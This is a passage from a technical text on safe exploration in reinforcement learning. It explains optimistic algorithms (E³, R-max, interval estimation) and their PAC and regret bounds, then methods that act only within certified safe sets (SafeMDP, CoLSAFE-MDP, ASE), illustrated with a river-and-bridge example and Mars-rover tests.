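A pessimistic planner keeps to the actions its records cover, so it never finds out whether an untried action would have been better. The first learning algorithms with proofs of near-optimality instead have the agent try every action that might turn out well, and the proofs bound how often this goes wrong.

An agent without prior knowledge can only recognise a good action by trying the alternatives and comparing the results, as Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) point out in *R-max*. Some alternatives will be bad, but an agent that refuses to risk any of them gives up on finding the optimum. There are only finitely many state-action pairs to learn about, and the agent may be in use for a very long time. In the river example with a ladder in the pit, the agent loses 0.38 each time it falls. If it falls a hundred times before giving up on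 a useless bridge, it loses 38 in total, which is 0.000038 per step over a million steps. Kearns and Singh call such early losses "youthful mistakes", and an agent judged by its average reward can recover from them.

Systematic exploration is also much faster than random exploration. Suppose an agent faces a chain of ten states with four actions in each. One action moves it to the next state, the other three send it back to the start, and only the right action in the last state gives a reward. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward about once in $4^{10}$ attempts, or roughly a million. An agent that remembers which actions failed can go straight to the first state it hasn't solved and try a new action there. It reaches the reward in fewer than 400 steps, with at most 30 wrong choices.

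### E³: explore or exploit

Kearns and Singh's algorithm, Explicit Explore or Exploit (E³), classifies whole states as known or unknown. A state is known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for its learned model to be accurate, so every state-action pair in a known state is a known pair.

At the start, every state is unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. If a state becomes known after $m$ visits, the agent can make at most $S(m-1)$ visits across $S$ states before one of them becomes known. With ten states and $m = 1{,}000$, at least one state is known after 9,991 steps of wandering, not necessarily consecutive, and all ten are known after 10,000.

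When the agent arrives in a known state, it makes two plans. Both use a model that replaces all the unknown states with a single imaginary state that the agent can never leave.

- In the exploitation plan, the imaginary state pays nothing, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward. This is the pessimistic model from the previous section.
- In the exploration plan, only the imaginary state pays, so the best policy is the one with the highest escape probability.

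If the exploitation plan's value is close enough to the optimal value, the agent uses that plan. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan for $H$ steps and goes back to balanced wandering as soon as it reaches an unknown state.

The explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees that at least one of these plans is useful. Let $G$ be the maximum value and $\alpha$ any tolerance. Then either some policy earns within $\alpha$ of the optimal $H$-step value without leaving the known states, or some policy leaves them within $H$ steps with probability at least $\alpha/G$.

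To prove this, we divide the optimal policy's possible $H$-step paths into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. If the paths that stay account for all but $\alpha$ of the optimal value, the optimal policy is near-optimal in the model where unknown states give no reward. Otherwise, the paths that leave must contribute at least $\alpha$. No path's return exceeds $G$, so the paths that leave have a total probability of at least $\alpha/G$.

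The agent can use this without knowing the optimal policy. Its exploration plan has the highest escape probability of any policy in the model, so it escapes at least as often as the optimal policy would, apart from model error. An E³ agent can therefore reduce the escape term in the pessimistic bound, which a purely cautious agent cannot. With a maximum value of 10 and $\alpha = 0.2$, at least one in 50 exploration attempts succeeds on average.

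In the basic version, the agent knows the optimal value, so it can check whether its exploitation plan is good enough. Kearns and Singh remove this assumption by having the agent compute the exploration plan first and exploit only if the best escape probability is below the threshold. The agent therefore explores everything it can reach in reasonable time before it tries to collect reward. For practical use, they suggest exploring with a probability that falls over time, for example as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. They also admit that their polynomial bounds are far too large to claim immediate practical relevance.

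### R-max: a single optimistic plan

Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, R-max, uses only one plan at a time. At the start, every pair is unknown, and the agent plans with the optimistic model from the previous section, in which every unknown pair leads to the highest possible reward. It follows the best plan for $H$ steps, then plans again. Once it has tried a pair $m$ times, it replaces the optimistic assumption for that pair with the observed frequencies.

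The optimistic form of the bound then plays the same role as the explore-or-exploit lemma. If the agent's shortfall exceeds the sum of the truncation, model error and slack terms by $\alpha$, its escape probability must be at least $\alpha(1-\gamma)/R$. So at any time the agent is either close to optimal or reasonably likely to learn something new, and it never needs to determine which case holds.

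Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. They doubted that E³ would extend to such games, because an opponent can block an exploration plan. But if an opponent keeps an R-max agent away from unknown pairs, the agent stays among known pairs, where its model is accurate, so it earns roughly what it expected. Optimism was already common in reinforcement learning, but Brafman and Tennenholtz say earlier work used it without theoretical justification.

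### Interval estimation: using partial evidence

An R-max agent ignores its observations of a state-action pair until it has tried the pair $m$ times, then treats its estimate as exact. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a method that uses each observation as it arrives.

A slot machine with several arms illustrates the idea. The player keeps a confidence interval for the average payoff of each arm and always pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. If the intervals contain the true averages, an arm chosen this way is close to the best one available when its interval is narrow, and the player learns a lot from the pull when the interval is wide.

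Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) extends this to transition probabilities. For each pair, the agent considers all distributions within some $L_1$ distance of its observed frequencies and plans with the most favourable ones. A standard bound, which Strehl and colleagues use in their analysis of R-max, puts the distance after $n$ tries at no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\big[\ln(2^S - 2) + \ln(1/\delta)\big]}{n}}$$

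with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten possible next states and 95% confidence, this is 0.45 after 100 tries and 0.045 after 10,000. The model error of $e = 0.002$ used in the previous section's example would take about five million tries of each pair.

A bridge that never holds shows how MBIE differs from R-max. With the ladder in place, crossing is better than staying if $9p + 1.62(1-p)$ exceeds 2, which requires $p$ above about 0.05. Suppose the agent knows that the bridge leads either to the good place or to the pit. An R-max agent that requires $e = 0.002$ will fall about 1.8 million times before it changes its plan. For an MBIE agent with 95% intervals, the most favourable $p$ drops below 0.05 after about 700 falls, and the agent then stays on the bank. It loses about 270 in total value from the falls, compared with about 700,000 for the R-max agent.

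Strehl and Littman prove PAC guarantees for MBIE and for a simpler variant that adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with the bonus shrinking as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Roderick and colleagues base their safe algorithm on MBIE rather than R-max because R-max explores exhaustively, while MBIE explores only states that could lie on the way to the goal.

### Counting the mistakes

The lemmas so far concern one plan at a time. To get a PAC guarantee from them, Strehl and colleagues use a counting argument.

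If a pair becomes known after $m$ tries, an agent with $S$ states and $A$ actions can try unknown pairs at most $SAm$ times in its whole life. Whenever its policy is more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ below optimal, its chance of trying an unknown pair in the next $H$ steps is at least some $q$, which is roughly $\varepsilon$ divided by the maximum value. It will therefore use up all $SAm$ tries after about $SAm/q$ stretches of $H$ steps, and the number of bad steps is at most about

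$$\frac{SAmH}{q}.$$

Multiplying the count by a constant and by $\ln(1/\delta)$ makes this hold with probability $1-\delta$ rather than on average. Once every pair is known, the agent can no longer escape to an unknown one, and only the truncation error, model error and slack remain.

With ten states, two actions, $m = 1{,}000$, $H = 66$ and $q = 0.01$, the agent can try unknown pairs 20,000 times, and the bound is 132 million bad steps. Nearly all of these steps would be in attempts that never reach an unknown pair.

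The value of $m$ depends on how accurate the model has to be. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's original proof, $m$ is at least $(4SHR/\varepsilon)^3$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance on the average reward per step. For ten states, a horizon of 50 steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum reward, this means eight trillion tries of every state-action pair. Strehl and colleagues' sharper analysis for discounted rewards gives about 160,000 tries, ignoring a constant factor, for ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum value. Much of the size of the early bounds therefore came from how they were proved.

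### The best known rates

With rewards between 0 and 1, the sharper analysis makes $m$ grow like $S/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$. Dividing by $q \approx \varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ and multiplying by $SA$ and by a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives Strehl and colleagues' 2009 bound for R-max. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of bad steps is at most

$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

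In the example with ten states and a tolerance of 1 out of 10, this is 200 million. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by eight. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million, or by a thousand if the tolerance grows in proportion to the maximum value.

One factor of $S$ comes from learning the probability of every possible next state. Delayed Q-learning, which Strehl and colleagues analyse alongside R-max, avoids this factor by keeping one optimistic value for each state-action pair instead of a model. Its bound is $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$, which is smaller than the R-max bound only if there are more than $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2)$ states, or 100 in the example. A better bound doesn't guarantee better results in practice, where Strehl and Littman report that MBIE earns far more than Delayed Q-learning. Later analyses removed the extra factor of $S$ for a model-based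 learner too.

Strehl and colleagues also prove that on some problems a learner must take at least about $(SA/\varepsilon^2)\ln(S/\delta)$ bad steps. The proof covers learners that choose actions deterministically and change their policy only in the state they have just visited, but Strehl and colleagues expect the same result for other learners. This lower bound matches the bound for Delayed Q-learning in its dependence on the number of states but not on $\varepsilon$, and it does not include $\gamma$.

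For regret in episodic tasks, the upper and lower bounds do meet, apart from constants and logarithms. If episodes last $H$ steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next, the best algorithms have a regret of about

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

after $K$ episodes, and no algorithm can achieve a lower rate on every such problem. With ten steps per episode, ten states and two actions, the average shortfall after two million episodes is about 0.1 out of a possible 10. Because the bounds meet, learning substantially faster than this requires extra assumptions about the problem.

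### What happens at a trap

All three algorithms cross the bridge almost immediately, whatever $p$ is. The E³ agent starts with balanced wandering, so it crosses on its first or second step, and the optimistic R-max and MBIE agents cross at once. If the pit is a trap and $p$ is 0.1, nine out of ten agents end up there permanently. The PAC guarantee still holds for them, because it concerns only how close an agent's value is to the optimal value from its current state.

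The early papers acknowledge that an agent may never recover from its early mistakes. Kearns and Singh explain that under discounting, an agent cannot make up for early losses, so the most one can ask is that it ends up with a near-optimal policy for the state it has reached. Strehl and Littman imagine a first action that determines whether the agent enters a rich region or a separate, poor one. The agent can only guess, and they consider it unfair to penalise a wrong guess forever. Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state and consider their results interesting mainly when every state can be reached from every other.

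This is a sensible way to compare learning algorithms, since an agent without prior information could not have known better. But it is nearly useless as a safety guarantee, because limiting the agent to 132 million bad steps does not protect the robot if one of them can destroy it. Strehl and Littman also propose average loss, a measure based on the rewards the agent actually receives, and prove that a PAC guarantee implies a low average loss. But average loss still compares those rewards with the optimal value from each state the agent visits, so time spent in the pit adds nothing to the loss.

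Regret bounds assume that the agent can't be trapped permanently. In an episodic task, an agent that falls into a trap loses at most one episode's reward. For an agent that never restarts, the bounds usually involve the diameter $D$, which Bossens and Bishop define as the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the agent takes the best route. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, any learner's worst-case regret over $T$ steps is at least on the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$. A trap makes $D$ infinite, so an upper bound that grows with $D$ no longer limits the regret.

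Strehl and colleagues consider it an advantage that PAC bounds don't depend on the diameter, which may be hard to know in advance. But this also means that a PAC bound doesn't change when the environment contains a trap. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so a regret bound that depends on the diameter at least shows that the guarantee has failed.

### Simulators and resets

Defenders of optimistic exploration can reply that many tasks let the agent recover from its mistakes. A video game restarts after every loss, and a mistake in a simulator wastes only some computing time. Avoiding mistakes while training on such tasks only slows learning.

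Resets also make learning easier. Strehl and Littman note that if an agent can always return to a fixed starting state, it can find a near-optimal policy from there in a number of tries that doesn't depend on the number of states. This is impossible in general without resets.

A simulator that can start from any state removes the exploration problem entirely, because the agent can sample any pair it likes without having to travel there. For this setting, Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, prove that about

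$$\frac{SA\,\ln(SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough to estimate the optimal value of every action to within $\varepsilon$, ignoring a constant factor, and that in the worst case no method needs substantially fewer. In the example with ten states and a tolerance of 1, this comes to about 120,000 samples at 95% confidence. The R-max bound allowed 200 million bad steps, although that figure counts mistakes on the way to learning and this one counts all the data.

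The reply is convincing for games and any other task where the simulator is the real environment. It is weaker for a physical robot, because a reset puts the robot back at the start but doesn't repair it. Bossens and Bishop make a similar point about systems that run continuously without resets, where failure is less forgiving than in a video game. An agent trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. If the simulator gives the bridge a $p$ of 0.5 and the real value is 0.1, the agent will have finished exploring before it sees the river. It will then cross the real bridge and fall nine times out of ten.

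## Act only inside a set proved safe, and enlarge it

An agent can avoid such falls by taking only actions it has already proved safe. Its designers give it a small safe set to start with, in which it can stay forever without a violation. What it learns there lets it prove that some further actions are safe, so it adds them to the set and repeats the process from the larger set.

To prove anything about an untried action, the agent has to know that the action resembles one it has tried. In the river example, suppose a second bridge of the same make stands a foot above the grass. The agent can cross this practice bridge thousands of times because falling from it does no harm. If the two bridges behave alike, the agent can learn whether the real bridge is safe without stepping on it.

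### A way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Moldovan and Abbeel, defines safety as returnability to keep the agent out of traps: a safe way back must exist. They compare this to a skier who avoids a valley with no lift, and to a novice pilot who flies a model helicopter low enough that it will land safely if shut down.

In their definition, the agent leaves a home state and follows an exploration policy until its operator recalls it at a random time, perhaps because fuel is running low. The exploration policy is safe if some return policy then brings the agent home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

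A single return policy has to achieve this across all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose the only way home is either an upper path or a lower one, with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. A way home exists, but an agent that has to commit to one path gets home only half the time.

The agent also can't simply plan with its average model. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open, with probability 0.8, or always locked. In the average model, each push opens the gate with probability 0.8, so the model predicts that an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home. But a locked gate stays locked however often the agent pushes, so its real chance of getting home is 0.8.

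Moldovan and Abbeel prove that testing a policy for safety in this sense is NP-hard. They translate 3SAT, a logic problem, into a journey home. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". To get home, the agent must cross one row of three squares for each clause. Each square stands for one option, and the agent can leave it only if that option holds. The agent considers every assignment equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies all the clauses. A polynomial-time safety test would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

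Their algorithm replaces the exact probability of return with a lower bound that is easy to compute. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average transition probability, and the expectation runs over the environments the agent considers possible. The penalty is zero if those environments all agree. For the gate, it is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$ per push. The bound $v$ on the chance of getting home then satisfies $v = 0.8 + 0.2v - 0.32$, so $v = 0.6$. The true chance is 0.8, so the bound doubles the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. This is cautious, but it rules out some policies that are safe enough. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid-world tests.

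With this bound, the agent can solve the problem in two stages. It first finds the best return policy from every state, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then finds the exploration policy under which it learns the most while keeping the bound above the safety level. This second problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which linear programming solves efficiently.

They tested the method on a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones. Without safety constraints, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) by 3,214. At a safety level of 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, at 0.90 it was 12,660, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. The rover learned more with safety constraints because it stayed mobile. When it planned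 with the average model, it did as badly as it had without constraints, even at a nominal safety level of 0.98.

A safety level of 0.98 allows a 2% chance of being stranded. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as the new home state, so the 2% limit applies to each plan separately. It doesn't limit the chance of getting stranded at some point in 15,000 steps.

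Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against defining safety by a set of safe states or actions. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster, an agent with a safety level of 0.98 can take it twice but not three times, so the action is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. This objection applies only if individual actions may carry some risk. The methods below certify only actions that have no chance of disaster if the agent's estimates are correct, so a set of safe actions makes sense for them.

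### SafeMDP and Gaussian processes

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simplify the problem by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, which must stay at or above a threshold $h$. The agent can get a noisy measurement of $g(s)$ only by visiting $s$. For example, an agent crossing a river on planks might know which plank each step leads to but not how much weight each plank can bear.

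The SafeMDP algorithm estimates the safety value with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurement, the value at each state has a normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two states, which is usually larger for states that are closer together. A measurement at one state therefore also changes the estimates at nearby states.

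For example, suppose every plank's safety value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0, and the agent measures a value of 2 at one plank without noise. If the next plank's value has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, its mean becomes $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. Two standard deviations below the mean is 0.93, which is above the threshold, so the agent can consider the plank safe. For a plank further away, with a correlation of 0.5, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.87. Two standard deviations below the mean is then $-0.73$, so the agent first needs to measure a plank closer to that one.

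The version of SafeMDP that has a proof also assumes that the safety value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the lower limit at a certified state is 0.3 above the threshold and $L$ is 0.1 per metre, every state within three metres passes the safety test. The agent adds such a state to its safe set only if it can reach the state in one step from the current set and return through states that pass the test.

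To choose where to measure next, the agent considers only certified states where a very good result would certify at least one more state. Among these, it picks the one with the widest confidence interval and goes there by the shortest safe path.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, its safe set contains every state that any learner could certify from the same starting set if it knew the safety values to within $\varepsilon$. The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the region and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, and is larger if the safety value can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

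The proof needs very wide confidence intervals. The agent takes $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on each side of the mean, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\, I_t \ln^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be and $I_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide. For $\delta = 0.05$ and the 525 measurements of their Mars test, this comes to more than 480 standard deviations. An agent with such intervals would hardly certify anything, so the tests use $\beta_t = 2$, or about 1.4 standard deviations. According to the model, a state at the edge of certification then has a chance of about 8% of being unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues say that this setting aims at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They do add a margin elsewhere, because the simulated rover can climb 30° but the threshold is set at 25°.

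The test area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version that always measured the most uncertain safe state was also safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same time. Another version checked slopes but not whether the rover could return, and it quickly got stuck. A third checked whether the rover could return but ignored slopes. It drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

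### Adding a promise about reward

SafeMDP maps the safe region without regard to reward. SNO-MDP (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second phase in which the agent maximises reward inside the region it has certified. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe it as guaranteeing both safety and near-optimality. SNO-MDP models both safety and reward with Gaussian processes, and it can stop enlarging the safe set early, once the best policy it can identify stays within the certified region.

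Gaussian processes are slow with large amounts of data because the time to update them grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP, an algorithm by Murali and colleagues, keeps the two phases but replaces the Gaussian processes with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$ of each state. A new measurement changes only a few running totals, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

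The error of this estimate is at most

$$L\lambda + \text{(a noise term that shrinks roughly as } 1/\sqrt{n}\text{)}$$

after $n$ nearby measurements. The first part arises because the safety value can differ by up to $L\lambda$ between a state and the places where the agent took the measurements. More data doesn't reduce it. A smaller $\lambda$ does, but then fewer measurements count towards each estimate.

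The designer chooses a target error $\bar\beta$, which must exceed $L\lambda$. The agent explores until its intervals in the certified region are no wider than $2\bar\beta$. This takes at most $D\,|S|\,N$ steps, where $D$ is the longest shortest path between two certified states, $|S|$ the number of states and $N$ the number of nearby measurements that achieves the target. From then on, the agent plans with optimistic rewards, which exceed the true ones by at most $2\bar\beta$ per step. Adding this up over all discounted steps gives a shortfall of at most

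$$\frac{2\bar\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The experiments use $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The target error must therefore exceed 0.08 and the tolerance must exceed 16, equivalent to losing 0.16 of reward on every step. With a target error of 0.1, the noise level in the experiments and a grid of 20 by 20 cells, $N$ is about 100. If $D$ is 38, the distance between opposite corners, the limit on exploration is about 1.5 million steps. Murali and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, since each measurement also gives information about neighbouring cells.

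The near-optimality proof compares the agent with the best policy in the safe region, and it holds only if the agent has certified as safe the states that policy visits. SafeMDP's theorem guarantees that the certified set grows to a certain size, but the theorems for CoLSAFE-MDP do not. CoLSAFE-MDP's error margin also makes the agent cautious. In the Mars test described below, the agent certifies a neighbouring cell as less steep than 29° only if it estimates the slope of the current cell at less than about 21.5°.

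This test compared CoLSAFE-MDP with the early-stopping version of SNO-MDP on 40 by 40 cells of Martian terrain.

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Reported number of certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

The large saving in time is expected from the theory. The 1,979 certified states can't all be distinct safe cells, because the grid has only 1,600 cells and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The claim that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states is therefore doubtful. The comparison would favour CoLSAFE-MDP in any case, because early stopping is meant to leave part of the safe region unexplored. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method enlarges the safe set more cautiously and needs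 more iterations. This could matter more to a real rover than computing time.

### Learning from analogies

SafeMDP and its successors assume that the agent knows where every action leads, so they don't cover the bridge, where the agent has to learn the probability of falling. Roderick and colleagues drop this assumption in Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), which handles transitions that are both random and unknown.

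The agent receives its prior knowledge as analogies between state-action pairs. For any two pairs, an analogy matches each possible next state of one with a next state of the other. It also gives a limit $\Delta$ on how far the two sets of probabilities can differ:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - P(\alpha(s') \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\big| \le \Delta.$$

Here $\alpha(s')$ is the counterpart of $s'$. In the river example, the far end of the practice bridge is the counterpart of the far bank, and the grass below that bridge is the counterpart of the pit. If the bridges are identical, $\Delta$ is 0. The agent can use its estimate for the practice bridge as an estimate for the real one by widening the error bar by $\Delta$.

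An error bar, however narrow, doesn't show that a fall is impossible, so the agent also needs to know a number $\tau$ such that every transition has a probability of either zero or at least $\tau$. If the total error is below $\tau/2$ and the agent never falls from the practice bridge, its probability of falling from the real one is below $\tau/2$ and must therefore be exactly zero. A single fall from the practice bridge permanently rules out the real one.

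With $\tau = 0.1$, ten states and 95% confidence for a single pair, the interval from the previous section is narrow enough after about 7,900 practice crossings, or about 31,800 if the bridges may differ by $\Delta = \tau/4$. Much of the number of crossings comes from using a general-purpose interval. If a bridge fails at least one time in ten, the chance of 29 crossings in a row without a fall is below 5%. So if the bridges are identical, 29 practice crossings without a fall are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the bridge fails less than one time in ten.

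Before it adds actions to the safe set, the agent collects all state-action pairs with small enough errors and non-negative rewards, then removes three kinds: those it can't reach from the current safe set, those with no route back to it, and those that could lead to a state with no certified action. It repeats the removals until nothing changes. The remaining set is closed, meaning that certified actions lead only to states that also have a certified action.

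### Why the guarantee needs five assumptions

The minimum probability $\tau$ is one of five assumptions. Without it, no finite number of safe crossings could rule out a fall, since the bridge might fail only once in a billion crossings.

The agent must also start in a known safe set, or its first action could be fatal. It must be able to get from any state in this set to any other, so that it can experiment without getting stuck.

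The same must hold for the largest set that the agent could hope to certify. Roderick and colleagues define this as all pairs from which some policy leads back to the starting set with certainty and without a negative reward on the way. The safe optimum is the best value available inside it. (A later section discusses why the agent has to be compared with this weaker optimum.)

Requiring a way back can lower the value the agent can achieve. Suppose the real bridge never fails but can be crossed in only one direction. The good place on the far side gives a reward of 1 forever and is safe, but it lies outside the set because the agent can't return from it. The safe optimum is then 2, although crossing has a value of 9. If the agent can walk back over the bridge, the safe optimum is 9.

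Roderick and colleagues call a place like this a safe island and explain why they exclude it. Some islands have no safe exit, and an agent that enters one can still behave optimally there. Others have a safe exit that the agent hasn't yet proved safe. If such an island is small, it may offer nothing to practise on, and the agent could stay there forever while better rewards lie outside. To tell the two kinds apart, the agent would have to examine every way off every island, which could take a great deal of work.

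Another assumption concerns travel time. An ordinary learner gathers information about an action by taking it. An ASE agent may have to go to the practice bridge, learn something there, and come back to use it. The proof requires that it can reach any state in such a set with probability at least one half within a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions. This fails if every move is more likely to take the agent backwards than forwards, because the time to cover a distance then grows exponentially. (The paper's own example, a walk with equal chances of going forwards and backwards, isn't a real exception, since covering $n$ steps takes only on the order of $n^2$ moves.)

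The most demanding assumption is that the analogies are rich enough. It covers every safe set the agent might have reached and every action at that set's edge that belongs to the largest certifiable set. Some safe route must lead back from the action, and every unfamiliar pair on the route must have a counterpart inside the current set with $\Delta$ at most $\tau/4$. In the river example, the agent must be able to practise crossing, turning round and walking back inside its current set. If one necessary step has no counterpart, the agent may never certify the bridge and may fall short forever. SafeMDP doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't guarantee near-optimality.

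So the designer must give the agent enough knowledge to certify everything the best safe policy might use. Roderick and colleagues admit that this may seem stringent but argue it is necessary, because nobody knows in advance which actions that policy will need.

### Three policies and one theorem

ASE uses optimism to decide what to certify as safe, because certifying everything it could would waste a lot of time. The agent computes a goal policy by interval estimation, lists all the state-action pairs this policy might visit, and uses that list to decide what to do next.

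- If the whole list is certified and the agent is at one of the listed states, it follows the goal policy.
- If part of the list is uncertified, it follows an exploration policy, which goes to certified places where it can learn about the missing part.
- If the whole list is certified but the agent is somewhere else, perhaps at the practice bridge, it follows a switching policy that takes it back to a listed state.

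The agent can certify an action at the edge of the safe set only if it knows a way back, but the way back runs through states it doesn't know yet. To choose what to explore, it therefore searches outwards from the edge, one step at a time. When it finds a state-action pair whose error bar is too wide, it looks for counterparts inside the safe set and tries them. If the search finds nothing to try, the last assumption implies that the edge action can't be certified, so the agent removes it from its plans and computes a new goal policy.

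Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE meets their Safe-PAC-MDP criterion. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent stays safe however long it runs, and the number of steps $t$ at which

$$V^{\text{agent}}(t) < V^{\text{safe}}(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\tau$ and the travel time. (The published definition prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would make it count the good steps.)

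Safety follows by induction. The agent starts in a closed safe set, each enlargement keeps the set closed and safe as long as the error bars are correct, and all three policies choose actions from inside it. The proof accounts for every update of every error bar, so $\delta$ applies to the whole run.

The rest of the proof extends the counting argument for R-max and interval estimation. Under the goal policy, the agent is either near-optimal or has a reasonable chance of trying a pair it hasn't tested enough. Under the exploration policy, it reaches such a pair within a limited time with probability at least one half. The switching policy leads either to such a pair or back to the goal policy's states. As before, the agent can try such pairs only a limited number of times, which limits the number of bad steps.

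The number of tries required is again very large. With ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.1$, a tolerance of 1 and a travel time of ten steps, each state-action pair needs about five million, ignoring constants. Roderick and colleagues say that they did not aim for a tight bound and that it doesn't reflect the benefit of directing exploration towards the goal, which they show with experiments.

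### Tests on islands and platforms

The first test is a grid with a central island of 7 by 7 cells and four outer islands of 5 by 5, one of which contains the goal. A one-cell-wide strip of dangerous cells surrounds the central island, and the agent has to jump over the strip. Each move has a 60% chance of slipping to one side. The agent knows at the start which actions are certain to keep it on the central island, and it may treat the same action in two cells as identical if the cells are at most five cells apart.

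The second test is a simple platform game. The agent starts on an island with sand, ice and concrete. It jumps high from concrete, low from sand, and either way with equal probability from ice. Only a jump from concrete reaches the next island, and any other attempt to cross ends in a fall. The agent is allowed to assume that an action works the same way everywhere on a given surface.

Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with three unsafe learners: interval estimation, R-max and epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one. All three could use the analogies too. They also built safe versions of R-max and epsilon-greedy that were restricted to certified actions, as well as a version of ASE that enlarged its safe set in all directions. None of the safe algorithms reached a dangerous state in either test. The unsafe ones encountered the following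 numbers on average:

| | Interval estimation | R-max | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 85 | 5,016 | 915 |
| Platform game | 83 | 542 | 768 |

Because it explored more narrowly, interval estimation visited dangerous states on the grid about one-sixtieth as often as R-max. But 85 such visits would still be far too many for a physical robot.

ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe algorithms before it settled on a good policy. In the platform game, it practised mainly on the right-hand side of the first island, where the concrete is, while the safe version of R-max explored much more widely. Restricting actions to the certified set was enough to keep all the safe algorithms out of danger, so ASE's advantage over the others was that it learned faster.

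The method works in these tests, where its prior knowledge is correct. The same people designed the simulated worlds and wrote the analogies, setting $\Delta$ to exactly zero for matching pairs, so the effect of a wrong analogy is untested. Suppose a designer declares the two bridges identical, but the real one is rotten and fails one time in twenty. Practice on the bridge above the grass would never reveal this, and after enough good crossings there, the agent would certify the real bridge. It would then have about a 64% chance of falling within its first 20 crossings.

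## Keep expected cost within a budget

If an agent using Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) falls from the practice bridge once, it will never try the real bridge, however much reward lies on the far side. Many tasks don't require such strictness. A delivery robot may scrape a wall now and then as long as the repairs stay affordable, and a machine may tolerate some wear. For such tasks, designers can give the agent a budget for expected harm and let it decide which risks to take within that budget.

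In the constrained Markov decision process from the first section, every action has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. With a budget $d$ and episodes of $H$ steps, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le d$$

For agents that never restart, both sums are infinite and discounted. The shortfall now compares the agent with the best policy *within the budget*.

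### Why the best policy may toss a coin

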